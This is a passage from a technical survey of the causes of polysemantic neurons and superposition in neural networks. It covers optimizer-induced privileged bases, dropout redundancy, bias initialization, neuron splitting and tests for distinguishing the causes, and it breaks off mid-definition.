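Contrary to this argument's prediction, some coordinates of the residual stream in trained transformers take values far larger than the rest. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found such outliers in 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates at a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model.

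One test for a privileged basis is to treat the coordinates of one token's vector as a sample and compute their kurtosis. Without a privileged basis, the vector should be a sum of randomly oriented directions. The coordinates of a random direction look like independent Gaussian numbers, and so do those of a sum of such directions, so the kurtosis should be about 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation of the same vectors.

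Two possible causes of the outliers were the normalization step, which treats coordinates slightly differently, and the limited precision of computer arithmetic. The outliers remained when the researchers replaced the normalization with a version that is identical in every rotated basis. To test precision, they trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. These models reached essentially the same loss as the original, and the kurtosis of their streams fell to about 3. When all layers shared one rotation, the heavy tails reappeared in the basis where the layers computed. Something in training produced special axes that the model did not need, and the remaining possible cause was Adam, the standard optimizer for language models.

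Adam divides each parameter's step by an estimate of how large that parameter's gradients have been, so on the first step it moves every parameter by the same amount. If the gradient is $(3, 1)$, plain gradient descent moves in proportion to $(3, 1)$ and Adam in proportion to $(1, 1)$. In axes rotated by 45 degrees, the same gradient is $(1.41, 2.83)$. Adam again moves by $(1, 1)$, which is $(1.41, 0)$ in the original axes, so its step depends on the choice of axes. Plain gradient descent takes the same step in either set of axes.

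In *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories separately with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent plus momentum. Excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent, which needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This is strong evidence that Adam causes the privileged basis in that model.

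Kurtosis is weaker evidence about polysemanticity, because a few outliers can make it very high while the other coordinates stay thoroughly mixed. If one coordinate out of $d$ is huge and the rest are small, the kurtosis is about $d$. Caples and Neuhaus mention only early signs that learned features line up with the outlier coordinates.

The effect may also differ under newer optimizers such as Muon, a variant of which was used to train the large language model Kimi K2. Muon, described in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), rescales the update of a whole weight matrix $M$ by $(MM^\top)^{-1/2}$. If we rotate the matrix, the update rotates with it, so Muon by itself does not depend on the choice of axes. But developers who use Muon typically train the embeddings with Adam, and the embeddings write directly into the residual stream.

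### When a nonlinearity fails to align features

Chan's *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes three cases of polysemanticity without superposition. In the first, features lie in perpendicular directions that are not aligned with the neuron axes. This misalignment needs an explanation because MLP neurons have a privileged basis, and Chan offers several.

One possible cause is that training stops at a good but imperfect solution, which Chan considers among the most likely alternatives to superposition. Sparse features make this easier. Suppose the two neurons have a ReLU and a rotation of 45 degrees, and each feature is independently on (1) with probability $p$ and otherwise off (0). The readings $\sqrt{2}\,a_1$ for feature 1 and $\sqrt{2}\,(a_2 - a_1)$ for feature 2 are exact unless both features are on. In that case they are 0 and 2 instead of 1 and 1, so the expected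 squared error is $2p^2$. At $p = 0.01$, perfect alignment would lower the loss by only 0.0002, and Chan argues that regularization or gradient noise can easily outweigh such a small incentive.

Chan trained networks to compute absolute values or pairwise ANDs, with enough neurons for a clean solution. Under many settings, the smaller networks got stuck at a low but nonzero loss, even with large batches and different optimizers. But getting stuck cannot fully explain the polysemanticity, because the wide networks mentioned earlier were polysemantic even at zero loss.

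Features can appear to share directions because training was too short. In a first run reported in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, about 82 percent of features appeared to share directions when each was absent from 99 percent of inputs, even though the autoencoder had 20 dimensions for 20 features. Rare features occur in few training batches, so their directions take longer to separate.

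Another explanation is that the features are correlated. If two features of equal variance have correlation $\rho$, their sum accounts for a fraction $(1+\rho)/2$ of the variance of each, which is 95 percent at $\rho = 0.9$. A single neuron can then represent both features with little loss of information. Data contain many correlations that people don't notice, such as traces of camera processing in photographs. Chan doubts, however, that correlation explains the clearest cases in language models, where the features seem entirely unrelated.

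In the last of these explanations, the task itself calls for mixing. To multiply two numbers, a network can use the identity

$$xy = \tfrac14 (x+y)^2 - \tfrac14 (x-y)^2$$

and approximate each square with ReLUs. Chan trained a network with four neurons to do this and found much the same structure across random seeds. Its neurons respond when either $x$ or $y$ is large, so someone who varied one input at a time would call them polysemantic.

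The sum and difference are $x$ and $y$ rotated by 45 degrees and rescaled, but here the angle affects how well neurons can approximate $xy$. If $x$ and $y$ are independent with mean zero, neurons that each take only one of them as input explain none of the variance of $xy$, however many there are. For standard Gaussian inputs, the best multiple of $|x+y| - |x-y|$, which four ReLUs can compute, explains about 88 percent.

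One could reply that $x+y$ and $x-y$ are the natural features for multiplication, so the neurons are monosemantic. Chan partly sympathizes with this view. A reader of the post made a related point about thermodynamic entropy, which rises when a gas warms and also when two gases mix. A neuron that tracked entropy would look polysemantic to anyone who didn't know the concept.

### Nonlinear features and codes without features

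Chan's second case does not assume that activations are a sum of feature directions. Under that assumption, scaling a direction changes only how strongly a feature is present. But when Black and colleagues scaled the activations of one InceptionV1 layer, the predicted label changed from cougar to fire screen for one image and from Shetland sheepdog to dishrag for another. Chan cautions that this may not apply to transformers, whose normalization largely removes overall scale.

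Attention provides a different example. A head's attention weights over earlier tokens add up to 1, so more attention to one token means less to the others. Each token's contribution therefore depends on the other tokens present, and the head's output is not a sum of separate contributions. Chan reports that Anthropic researchers saw a one-layer transformer develop nonlinear representations through a similar mechanism when they forced its activations to be sparse. A penalty meant to produce cleaner neurons can thus make the network's representations harder to interpret. Chan still expects linear features to explain most of what networks do, because linear probes and interventions along single directions work well.

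The third case is a code with no meaningful features. A single neuron could store three on-off values as a binary number:

$$a = f_1 + 2f_2 + 4f_3$$

An activation of 5 would mean features 1 and 3 are on. The expression $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-3) - \mathrm{ReLU}(a-4)$ is 1 when $a$ is at least 4 and 0 otherwise, which recovers $f_3$. Subtracting $4f_3$ and repeating the step with smaller thresholds recovers the rest. Proofs about how much a network can memorize use constructions like this.

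Chan thinks training is unlikely to find the published versions, which often need extremely large or small weights. Precision also limits them, since a 16-bit activation has at most 65,536 values and can therefore hold at most 16 such features. But a network that has to memorize large amounts of patternless data might learn something similar, and current methods could not cleanly distinguish it from other causes of polysemanticity.

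Whether the binary code counts as superposition depends on the definition. Chan requires features to lie in nearly perpendicular directions, which excludes the code. The definition that Shi and colleagues adopt allows any decoder, so it would include the code as nonlinear superposition. Chan does not demonstrate polysemanticity without superposition in a real model for any of the three cases.

### Redundancy as protection against noise

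Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, give a reason for a network to spread features on purpose, so to speak. Their main example is dropout, a training method that sets a random fraction $D$ of a layer's activations to zero. They treat each layer as a communication channel that loses some of its symbols. If the layers can carry an amount of information $C$ without noise and the code has no redundancy, $N$ dropout layers reduce it to about

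$$C(1-D)^N$$

because each layer loses a fraction of what the last one passed on. An error-correcting code spreads information so that later layers can restore what is missing, and the network can then carry about $C(1-D)$ through any number of layers. With 20 percent dropout and ten layers, this is 80 percent of $C$ instead of 11 percent.

The argument shows that dropout favors redundancy, but redundancy does not require mixed neurons. Consider 100 neurons without a nonlinearity, 20 percent dropout, and surviving activations scaled up by 1.25 to keep the average unchanged. All feature directions are perpendicular, and one feature is on at strength 1. The expected squared errors of a linear readout are then:

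| Arrangement | Error on the active feature | Total error on the others |
|---|---|---|
| 100 features, one neuron each | 0.25 | 0 |
| 100 features, each spread evenly over all neurons | 0.0025 | 0.2475 |
| 10 features, ten private neurons each | 0.025 | 0 |
| 10 features, each spread evenly over all neurons | 0.0025 | 0.0225 |

With either number of features, mixing leaves the total error unchanged but replaces occasional large errors on the active feature with small errors on all features. Mixing does better than private copies only if a later ReLU can remove the small errors or if the loss penalizes large errors more heavily, as in the 50-neuron networks trained on the fourth power of the error.

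Marshall and Kirchner's experiments support the part of the argument about redundancy. They trained a very deep network to preserve its input under dropout and estimated how much information about the input reached each layer. After training, the information no longer fell exponentially with depth. They also trained an image autoencoder with different dropout rates and measured how the variance of its activations was distributed over perpendicular directions. More dropout generally concentrated the variance in fewer directions, as expected from redundancy. In later layers the variance dropped off in a step, which is typical of an error-correcting code, though the step was not sharp.

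None of these tests counts the features on a neuron. The variance along the principal directions does not change under rotation, so private copies and fully mixed neurons can give the same result. In the language model GPT-2 XL, the variance fell off slowly at every layer, which suggests little redundancy by this measure.

Dropout also seems to reduce the number of features. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on a network's activations and calculated an effective number of features from how evenly the total activation was divided among the learned directions. This number fell under dropout. If $n$ features each occupy $r$ of $m$ neurons, a neuron carries $nr/m$ features on average. If a 100-neuron layer went from 100 features on one neuron each to 50 features on four neurons each, the average would rise from one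 feature per neuron to two. Dropout could therefore increase polysemanticity while reducing superposition.

### Where the two labels fail

If polysemanticity is incidental whenever there are enough neurons for every feature, nearly everything in this section is incidental. But Lecomte and colleagues also trace it to chance collisions, and *Incidental polysemanticity* contrasts it with what low loss requires. These further conditions separate the cases:

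| Cause | Enough neurons? | Does mixing lower the training loss? | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation without special axes | Yes | No | A change of coordinates, without retraining |
| Unfinished or imperfect training | Yes | No | Longer or different training |
| Merged correlated features | Yes | Sometimes, if activity has a cost | Data in which the features vary separately |
| Multiplication | Yes | Yes | A different task, or a different list of features |
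| Binary codes | Depends on what counts as a feature | Possibly | Noise larger than the gaps between values |
| Redundancy under dropout | Yes | Sometimes, while dropout is on | Training without dropout, or room for private copies |

Rotation fits the broad definition of incidental polysemanticity but not its mechanism, since no two features compete for a neuron. Imperfect training is the closest match to incidental polysemanticity, because the outcome depends on the path of training and a solution without mixed neurons would perform at least as well.

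Mixing in neurons that multiply two inputs fits neither the "necessary" nor the "incidental" label. Four neurons are more than enough to represent two inputs, so a shortage of neurons doesn't make the mixing necessary, but the task would be impossible if the inputs were kept separate. Redundancy can be just as hard to classify, because mixing may lower the loss during training and then serve no purpose once dropout is switched off. Bereska and colleagues list rotation, incidental causes and redundancy under noise separately, which avoids stretching "incidental" to cover all three. Nonlinear features are even harder to classify, because both labels depend on counting features, and it is not clear what to count when the features' contributions are not additive.

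## How training choices and extra width change the number of mixed neurons

Lecomte and colleagues end their workshop paper by calling for measurements of how much performance a network must lose to avoid polysemantic neurons. Jermyn and colleagues had already found a case where it loses none. Their networks reached the same loss at every learning rate, with very different numbers of mixed neurons. Several later experiments on small networks also varied the training or the width and examined the neurons.

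### Starting from negative biases

In the main task of Jermyn and colleagues, each of 512 features is active on one input in 64, with a strength between 0 and 1, so about eight are active at a time. A fixed random matrix $P$ compresses the features into 64 numbers, and a layer of ReLU neurons has to recover them:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(A P f + b), \qquad \hat{f} = B h$$

To test a neuron, the researchers turn on one feature at a time at full strength. If $h_i(j)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ when only feature $j$ is on, its score is

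$$r_i = \frac{\max_j h_i(j)}{\sum_j h_i(j)}$$

A neuron counts as monosemantic if its score is above 0.999, but such a neuron can still fire occasionally when several other features add up.

The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, and the most polysemantic ones had positive biases. A rough calculation shows why. Two random directions in 64 dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{64} = 0.125$. A neuron whose input weights match one feature's direction receives 1 from that feature and about ±0.125 from each of the other 511. With no bias, it would fire for about half of those 511. A bias of −0.4 would silence nearly all of these responses, since 0.4 is more than three times the typical overlap.

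The bias also helps when several features are active. Eight active features produce interference of about 0.2, so a weak signal probably doesn't come from the neuron's own feature. In the trained networks, the monosemantic neurons responded only when their feature's strength exceeded about 0.4. When each feature was active on one input in 256, interference was weaker and the cutoff fell to about 0.3.

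The researchers tried starting training with all biases near −1. A neuron's typical input at the start is about 0.125 in size, so at first no neuron fires and every gradient is zero. A small weight decay on the biases then slowly pulls them toward zero until neurons begin to fire and learn. They switched the decay off for the second half of training so that the final network would minimize the original loss. Networks trained this way became highly monosemantic at every learning rate, with a loss as low as before or slightly lower. The starting value mattered little as long as it was below about −0.125, but above that the number of monosemantic neurons dropped sharply.

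An L1 penalty on the activations had a similar effect. The best network trained with the penalty was about as monosemantic as the one initialized with negative biases, but its task loss was higher. This is consistent with the toy model of chance collisions. The same penalty leads features to share neurons in that model, but it also removes most of the mixing, and chance collisions account for the rest.

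The negative start was less reliable on a harder task, outputting the absolute value of every feature. Some networks remained largely polysemantic unless the learning rate was high or the biases decayed more slowly. The more monosemantic networks also had lower loss, so the mixed neurons here belonged to worse solutions where training had got stuck. *Incidental polysemanticity* notes that a network might get stuck in a local optimum in this way when features share a neuron by chance.

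### The neurons that stay mixed

Even the networks with the fewest mixed neurons had some that responded to a large number of features. There were 33 of these neurons when the input had 32 numbers, 65 when it had 64, and 130 when it had 128.

The positive biases of these neurons keep their inputs above zero, where a ReLU changes nothing, so they compute a linear map. Jermyn and colleagues multiplied the matrices along this path to get the map from the 512 features to the 512 outputs. Its singular values, the factors by which it stretches perpendicular directions, were all either close to 0 or between 0.99 and 1.03. The map therefore copies the input almost as well as 64 dimensions allow. Extra linear neurons would not improve it, which explains why the band is about as large as the input, though not why it is always slightly larger.

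The diagonal entries of a projection onto 64 dimensions add up to 64. With 512 features, they average 0.125, so the map should return about an eighth of each feature's strength. The measured values ranged from 0.09 to 0.16. This small contribution helps because the monosemantic neurons output nothing for weak signals, while the best estimate of a feature's strength is never exactly zero. The linear neurons raise each output slightly, in proportion to how strong the feature appears to be.

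The neurons in this band respond to many features because the features are already mixed in the input, and the neurons lack the negative bias that would screen out all but one. Neither a shortage of neurons nor a chance collision explains them. They also lower the loss, so removing every polysemantic neuron from this network would make it slightly worse, even though it has twice as many neurons as features.

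In the networks trained at low learning rates, most mixed neurons fired for most features, and Jermyn and colleagues could not work out what these neurons were computing. The toy model of chance collisions cannot fully account for these networks, because in that model a neuron ends up with at most two features.

### More neurons for the same features

The researchers also varied the number of neurons, starting from 16. The loss fell until there were more neurons than features, then hardly changed, while the number of monosemantic neurons kept rising. The fraction of neurons that were monosemantic was highest at one neuron per feature, though longer training might have raised it in the widest networks.

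Jermyn and colleagues compared networks initialized with negative biases to networks initialized with biases around zero at each width. With 16 to 128 neurons, the losses were indistinguishable. The more monosemantic networks did slightly worse with 256, 384 and 512 neurons, and better with more than 512. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively conclude that polysemanticity compensates for having too few neurons. The loss differences fit this view, but the learning-rate results show that mixing can also persist when there are plenty of neurons.

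Some of the extra neurons improve estimates of features that already have a neuron. A single ReLU has one bend in its response, which the network uses to ignore weak signals. A second neuron adds another bend, so the combined response can be zero for weak signals, rise steeply for intermediate ones, and then closely follow the feature's true strength.

Extra neurons cannot prevent mixing when too many features are active at once. When the researchers made features more common in networks with 1,024 neurons, mixing began to increase once about 16 features were active at a time. At about 128, twice the number of input dimensions, almost no monosemantic neurons remained. With so many active features, the 64 input values no longer determine which features are on, so the layer can only estimate them.

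### Splitting neurons without adding weights

Wider layers require more computation. Jermyn and colleagues tried to offset this by leaving out connections at random, but the loss rose so much that dense layers did better for the same amount of computation. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) had more success by training a dense network first and then dividing its weights among more neurons.

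To split a neuron in two, they divide its inputs into two groups, $x_A$ and $x_B$, and give each copy one group:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x + b) \;\to\; \mathrm{ReLU}(w_A \cdot x_A + b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(w_B \cdot x_B + b)$$

Both copies of a split neuron keep its original bias and outgoing weights. The split changes what the network computes, because the sum of two ReLUs differs from the ReLU of a sum. The researchers then delete the smallest weights to restore the original number of nonzero weights, and continue training.

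The main example has 32 on-off inputs in eight groups of four, called clauses. The network must detect whether all four inputs of at least one clause are on. A dense network with eight neurons reached 78.7 percent accuracy. With 16 neurons and the same number of nonzero weights, accuracy rose to 88.7 percent when the inputs were split at random and 99.4 percent when each clause's inputs stayed together.

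The 99.4 percent figure is partly due to information the dense network never had, because the split was based on which inputs belong together. The random split did not use this information and still improved accuracy, so separating features can help even if nobody knows what the features are.

Counting the possible splits suggests why the random version helps and why it falls short. If each copy gets 16 of the 32 inputs, a given clause stays whole in about 10 percent of splits, and two given clauses stay whole in the same copy in only about 0.25 percent. In the dense network, every neuron receives every clause, so there are $8 \times 28 = 224$ cases in which a neuron receives a pair of complete clauses. After a random split, the expected number of such cases is below one. But the chance that a given clause stays whole in at least one of the eight neurons is only about 57 percent, so no single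 neuron can detect about three or four of the eight clauses.

Kong and colleagues derive a general version of this argument. Splitting each neuron into $\alpha$ copies reduces the expected number of neurons that receive two complete clauses of $k$ inputs by a factor of about $\alpha^{2k-1}$, which is 128 for two copies and clauses of four. Starting with about $\alpha^{k-1}\ln(C/\varepsilon)$ neurons, where $C$ is the number of clauses, is enough to keep every clause whole in at least one neuron with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$. For eight clauses and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is about 35 neurons, far more than the eight in the example. The argument counts only complete clauses, so it ignores interference from a neuron that receives one clause and most of another.

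Eight neurons are enough for eight clauses, although the researchers see the result as support for the idea that the dense network had to share neurons. In their data, "on" inputs lie between 3 and 3.5 and "off" inputs between 0 and 0.5. The inputs of a clause add up to at least 12 if all four are on and at most 11 otherwise, so a neuron with weights of 1 and a bias of −11.5 detects the clause perfectly. The dense network could have had one such neuron per clause and made no errors. Training led it to a worse solution, so the sharing was both unnecessary and harmful.

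The same problem appeared with more neurons. In a version with a trainable layer before the neurons, a dense network with 32 neurons for eight clauses reached 91.6 percent, and random splitting raised this to 94.4 percent. These networks trained for only 50 passes through the data, so longer training might have closed some of the gap.

To test whether the improvement comes from having more neurons or from giving the copies separate inputs, Kong and colleagues drew each copy's inputs at random, so that the inputs could overlap. They used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with features from a pretrained vision model. With 16 starting neurons, the dense network reached 69.7 percent accuracy, compared with 71.8 percent for overlapping inputs and 72.8 percent for separate ones. Most of the gain therefore did not depend on separate inputs. With 64 starting neurons, only separate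 inputs beat the dense network, by 0.2 points. Random draws can also leave some inputs disconnected from every copy of a neuron, which may explain part of the gap between overlapping and separate inputs.

Splitting helped most in narrow layers. Starting with eight neurons, random splitting raised accuracy on the same photographs from 57.8 to 65.9 percent, but with 128 neurons it made almost no difference. Grouping inputs by the similarity of their weights did no better than random splitting, either because the grouping missed the true features or because the exact grouping matters little.

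The weights also overlapped less after splitting. With eight clauses and eight original neurons, the average capacity per clause rose from 0.49 to 0.87 after clause-aware splits and to 0.86 after random ones. Capacity does not measure whether any single neuron still receives a whole clause, so it barely distinguishes the two kinds of split. The neurons' weight vectors also became less similar, at least partly because copies that share no inputs necessarily have perpendicular weights.

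### Neurons that settle on one cluster

Width can also give each feature many neurons of its own. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2026) trained networks with 4,096 neurons on 60-coordinate inputs from 25 clusters. In cluster $c$, coordinate $c$ is near 1 and the rest of the first 25 are near 0. The target depends only on coordinate $25 + c$, through a curve specific to the cluster, and the last ten coordinates are irrelevant. The networks receive no cluster labels, so they have to learn both which cluster an input belongs to and which coordinate matters there.

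The researchers call a neuron specialized if its weights lie mostly on the two coordinates that matter for one cluster:

$$S_j = \max_c \frac{\sqrt{w_{j,c}^2 + w_{j,25+c}^2}}{\|w_j\|} \ge 0.9$$

For a neuron specialized to cluster $c$, they then measure how much of its squared activation comes from that cluster:

$$M_j = \frac{\mathbb{E}[h_j^2 \mid c]}{\sum_r \mathbb{E}[h_j^2 \mid r]}$$

In the table below, a neuron counts as monosemantic if $M_j$ is above one half. This criterion is much looser than the 0.999 threshold of Jermyn and colleagues, and it concerns clusters of inputs instead of single features.

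The experiment compared ReLU and the smoother GELU with two gated activations, ReGLU and SwiGLU. A gated neuron computes two weighted sums of its input, applies a nonlinear function to one and multiplies the result by the other. The function is a ReLU in ReGLU and a smooth alternative in SwiGLU. A gated neuron counts as specialized only if both sets of weights point to the same cluster. The table covers active neurons, meaning those that together account for 99.9 percent of the layer's total weight-based importance.

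| Activation | Active neurons | Specialized (% of active) | Monosemantic (% of specialized) | Both (% of active) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 15.7 | 65.7 | 10 |
| GELU | 431 | 77.7 | 45.7 | 36 |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44.3 | 95.6 | 42 |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 57.7 | 71.8 | 41 |

If the weights were randomly oriented, almost no neurons would count as specialized. The ReLU network has the smallest share of neurons that are both specialized and monosemantic, but it has the largest number of them, about 400, because so many of its neurons are active.

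A specialized neuron is not always monosemantic, because specialization depends only on the direction of its weights, while its activation also depends on its bias and on inputs from other clusters. Coordinate $25 + c$ determines the target only in cluster $c$, but it varies just as much in the other clusters. A ReLU neuron with equal weights on coordinates $c$ and $25 + c$ and no bias is perfectly specialized ($S_j = 1$). But it also fires in the other 24 clusters whenever coordinate $25 + c$ is high enough, and only about 14 percent of its squared activation comes from its own cluster. With weights of 0.96 and 0.28 and a bias of −0.6, the neuron is equally specialized, but about 94 percent of its squared activation comes from its own cluster. A negative bias makes a neuron more selective here, as it does in the networks of Jermyn and colleagues.

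Gating with a ReLU can also silence a neuron outside its cluster, since the product is exactly zero whenever the gate is closed. This probably explains why the specialized ReGLU neurons are so selective. GELU and the smooth gate in SwiGLU let through small responses to negative inputs, and these can add up over the 24 other clusters. SwiGLU still predicted better despite its less selective neurons, with less than half the test error of ReGLU.

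A second experiment had 50 clusters but only 20 coordinates to identify them, so the cluster centers could not all be at right angles to one another. Even so, 99.5 percent of the specialized ReLU neurons were monosemantic. A nonlinear neuron can therefore respond almost exclusively to one cluster even when the clusters' directions must overlap.

Abedsoltan and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified version of the task with ReLU neurons and very small initial weights, each neuron turns toward the two directions of a single cluster early in training. The cluster depends only on the neuron's initial weights, and all $K$ clusters are equally likely. If there are at least $K \ln(K/\eta)$ neurons, every cluster gets at least one with probability $1 - \eta$ or more. For 256 clusters and $\eta = 0.01$, that is about 2,600 neurons.

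This reverses the process in the toy model of chance collisions, where each feature settles on a neuron and two features may settle on the same one. Here, each neuron settles on a cluster, and two neurons can settle on the same cluster without either becoming mixed. Extra width then adds duplicate neurons, and no neuron has to represent two clusters. Very small initial weights make this possible because the network's output stays near zero at first and the neurons barely influence one another.

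The theorem describes only that early stage and assumes unlimited data. In the fully trained ReLU network with 25 clusters, about 3,300 active neurons were not specialized. The toy model's $n^2/4m$ estimate would give almost no mixed neurons in a layer this wide, but it assumes that each feature ends up on one neuron. This task doesn't require that, and fitting a curved target takes several neurons.

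### Why enough width removes overlap in one model but not another

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained small networks to decide which of $k$ classes had the most evidence in the input. The evidence passed through a linear layer with $m$ dimensions. With fewer dimensions than classes, the class directions overlapped, and small changes to an input could make the network choose the wrong class. With one dimension per class ($m = k$), the overlap disappeared because the directions were at right angles, and all 1,000 attempts to fool the network failed.

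In the toy model of Lecomte and colleagues, by contrast, half the features still point exactly opposite to another feature at that width. The two experiments differ in data, penalty and objective.

The inputs of Stevinson and colleagues often contain evidence for several classes, so giving two classes opposite directions causes errors. Suppose the evidence for classes A, B and C is 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. If A and B have opposite directions and C is perpendicular to both, the scores are 0.1, −0.1 and 0.5, and the network wrongly picks C. With three perpendicular directions, the scores equal the evidence and the network correctly picks A. In the data of Lecomte and colleagues, however, only one feature is ever on. When only A has evidence, both arrangements give the right answer, so opposite directions cause no errors.

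The L1 penalty in the toy model determines how features overlap. Without it, many small negative overlaps could remain. The penalty turns these into a few complete overlaps and then keeps features that share a neuron from moving apart. Stevinson and colleagues did not add such a penalty to their synthetic task, so the feature directions there can keep separating.

The objectives also differ, though this is probably not the decisive difference. The toy model uses squared error after a ReLU, which sets negative overlaps to zero. The classifier uses cross-entropy on its raw scores, so negative scores still affect the loss. The autoencoders in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* also used squared error after a ReLU, yet their features separated fully once there was room. Those autoencoders had no L1 penalty, and their features could occur together. This suggests that the data and the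 penalty are the main reasons, although none of these experiments changed one factor at a time.

The classifier's neurons may be mixed even without overlap, because its linear middle layer has no privileged basis. The experiment therefore shows that enough width can remove superposition, but not that it removes polysemantic neurons.

The separation was also less complete in larger networks. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the output. On ten classes of photographs, the average overlap between class directions, measured as the absolute cosine, fell from 0.61 with a two-dimensional layer to 0.12 with a ten-dimensional one. Some of the remaining overlap may be useful, because giving the wrong classes negative scores can lower the cross-entropy loss. Ten directions spaced as far apart as possible have pairwise cosines of −1/9 (about −0.11).

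Training can also reduce how many of its available dimensions a network uses, so counting neurons or dimensions can overstate how many are in use. Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay, which pulls all weights toward zero, in transformers without the narrow layer. The representation had 384 dimensions for ten classes, but the number needed to explain 95 percent of its variance fell from 29 to 6. Attacks on the network increasingly followed the overlaps between class directions, as they had in networks with a narrow layer.

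### Copying a mixed neuron

*Incidental polysemanticity* suggests duplicating a mixed neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, and adding a little noise. This remedy is untested, but it might separate two features without retraining the whole network. Before the noise is added, the network's output is unchanged because the two half-strength copies add up to the original. The noise is essential because identical copies would receive identical gradients and stay identical.

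The toy model's theory suggests how well this should work. The model uses the same weights for writing and reading, so the equivalent step is to divide all the neuron's weights by $\sqrt{2}$ in both copies. Each feature is then spread evenly over two neurons, and noise makes one of its weights slightly larger. The penalty makes the larger weight grow and removes the other. The two features still point in nearly opposite directions, so they exert no force on each other. Each settles on a copy independently, so they should end up on different copies about half the time. Otherwise, they share one copy again and leave the other copy idle.

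Each repetition of the procedure should therefore halve the number of mixed neurons. With 256 features and 256 neurons, the expected number would fall from 64 to about one after six rounds. The layer would not have to grow, because its roughly 64 idle neurons could hold the copies. Getting the same result by only widening the layer would take more than 16,000 neurons.

If the features sometimes occur together, they should have a better than even chance of ending up on different copies, because sharing a neuron then causes errors that push them apart. The mixed neurons that Jermyn and colleagues found at low learning rates would be much harder to separate, because many of them fire for hundreds of features and one copy would at best halve the number per neuron.

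Kong and colleagues tested a related kind of split, but not this remedy directly. They gave the copies different inputs instead of adding noise, and kept the outgoing weights at full strength. If two features enter the layer as separate inputs, a random split into two equal groups also separates them about half the time. The improved accuracy shows that trained networks can benefit from divided neurons. But the remedy is meant for neurons whose sharing does not increase the loss, so its success can't be judged by accuracy. A direct test would have to count the mixed neurons before and after copying.

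## Telling the causes apart in a trained network

In the toy models, the experimenters knew the features, so they could see from the weights which ones shared a neuron. Nobody has a list of the features in a trained language model. A neuron that responds to both academic citations and Korean text could look the same whether the layer had fewer neurons than features, the two features happened to land on the same neuron at initialization, or the features ended up at an angle to the neuron axes, so looking at the neuron alone won't identify the cause. But the causes differ in how the network should respond to certain changes and in how many features the whole layer can hold.

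### Changing the network or its axes

Retraining the network with a wider layer can help tell the causes apart, provided it still represents the same $n$ features. If too few dimensions caused the sharing, overlap between directions should disappear once the width $m$ reaches $n$, as it did in small autoencoders without an activation penalty. If chance collisions caused it, sharing should decline more slowly, with about $n/2m$ of the features still sharing a neuron. If the features are rotated relative to the neurons, they should spread over more neurons as the layer grows, so their mixing should not decline.

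In practice, the number of features $n$ that a network stores may grow as the layer widens. A network that had left out rare features can use the extra neurons to store them, which leaves the layer as crowded as before. Mixing that persists in a wider layer therefore doesn't rule out a shortage of neurons. A slow decline in mixing could come from either a shortage or chance collisions, and telling them apart requires counting the features at each width.

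Retraining from another random seed is a weak test for accidents of initialization, because pairings can also change between runs when sharing is necessary. With 256 features and 256 neurons, chance collisions produce about 64 sharing pairs out of 32,640 possible pairs, so two runs should have about $64^2/32{,}640 \approx 0.13$ pairs in common. If the same features have only 128 dimensions and form opposite pairs, they have to share. If they are also independent and equally important, nothing favors one pairing over another, and two runs should still have only about $128^2/32{,}640 \approx 0.5$ pairs in common.

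Feature pairings that repeat across seeds suggest that the data or the task, rather than chance, determines them. Chan's multiplication network, for example, learned much the same structure from different seeds.

One could also keep the initial weights and change only the order of the training data. If the same pairs of features shared neurons again, the initial weights probably determined the pairing. That still wouldn't show that the sharing was avoidable, because the initial weights may well determine the pairing in a layer with more features than neurons too.

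*Incidental polysemanticity* suggests copying a neuron and continuing to train. This test is more informative because it measures changes in both loss and mixing. A control network should train for the same number of steps without the copies. If the layer had too few neurons for its features, the copies add capacity, so the loss should fall below the control's and some features should separate. If the features share a neuron by chance, they should separate about half the time, with no change in loss. Rotated features should stay mixed at the same loss, because separating them would not lower it. Neurons that multiply two inputs should also stay mixed, because the task requires the mixture.

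Adding one copy to a layer with thousands of neurons would hardly change the loss, so the test needs many copies at once. The loss can also fall even if the layer already had enough neurons. In Kong and colleagues' clause task, eight neurons were enough for eight clauses, yet splitting them raised accuracy because training had settled on a poor solution. One check is to retrain several times at the original width. If any run reaches the lower loss, the original number of neurons was sufficient.

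Rotating the axes requires no retraining. The researcher records the layer's activations and looks for a rotation that puts each feature on its own axis. Rotation preserves angles, so such a rotation exists if the feature directions are perpendicular, but not if two features point in opposite directions. It also can't exist if there are more features than axes. When the features are unknown, the researcher can search for the rotation with independent component analysis, since a sparse feature on its own axis usually has higher kurtosis than a mixture. But this method assumes that the activations are a linear mixture, which may not hold after a ReLU.

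Random rotations of a layer's activations provide a baseline for how selective its neurons are. If the neurons are no more selective than random directions, there is no sign that their axes are special. If they are clearly more selective, a random orientation of the features cannot fully explain their polysemanticity.

### Counting recoverable features

The remaining test asks how many features the layer holds per dimension. Shi and colleagues adopt a definition of superposition from Prieto and colleagues that makes this precise. Let $\psi$ be a decoder that estimates every feature from the activations $h$, and let

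$$R_i^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f_i - \psi(h)_i)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f_i)}$$

be the share of feature $i$'s variance that the decoder accounts for. A set $F$ of features is in superposition, for a tolerance $\varepsilon$, if it meets two conditions:

- Overlap: for every feature $i$ in $F$ there is another feature $j$ in $F$ with $w_i \cdot w_j \neq 0$.
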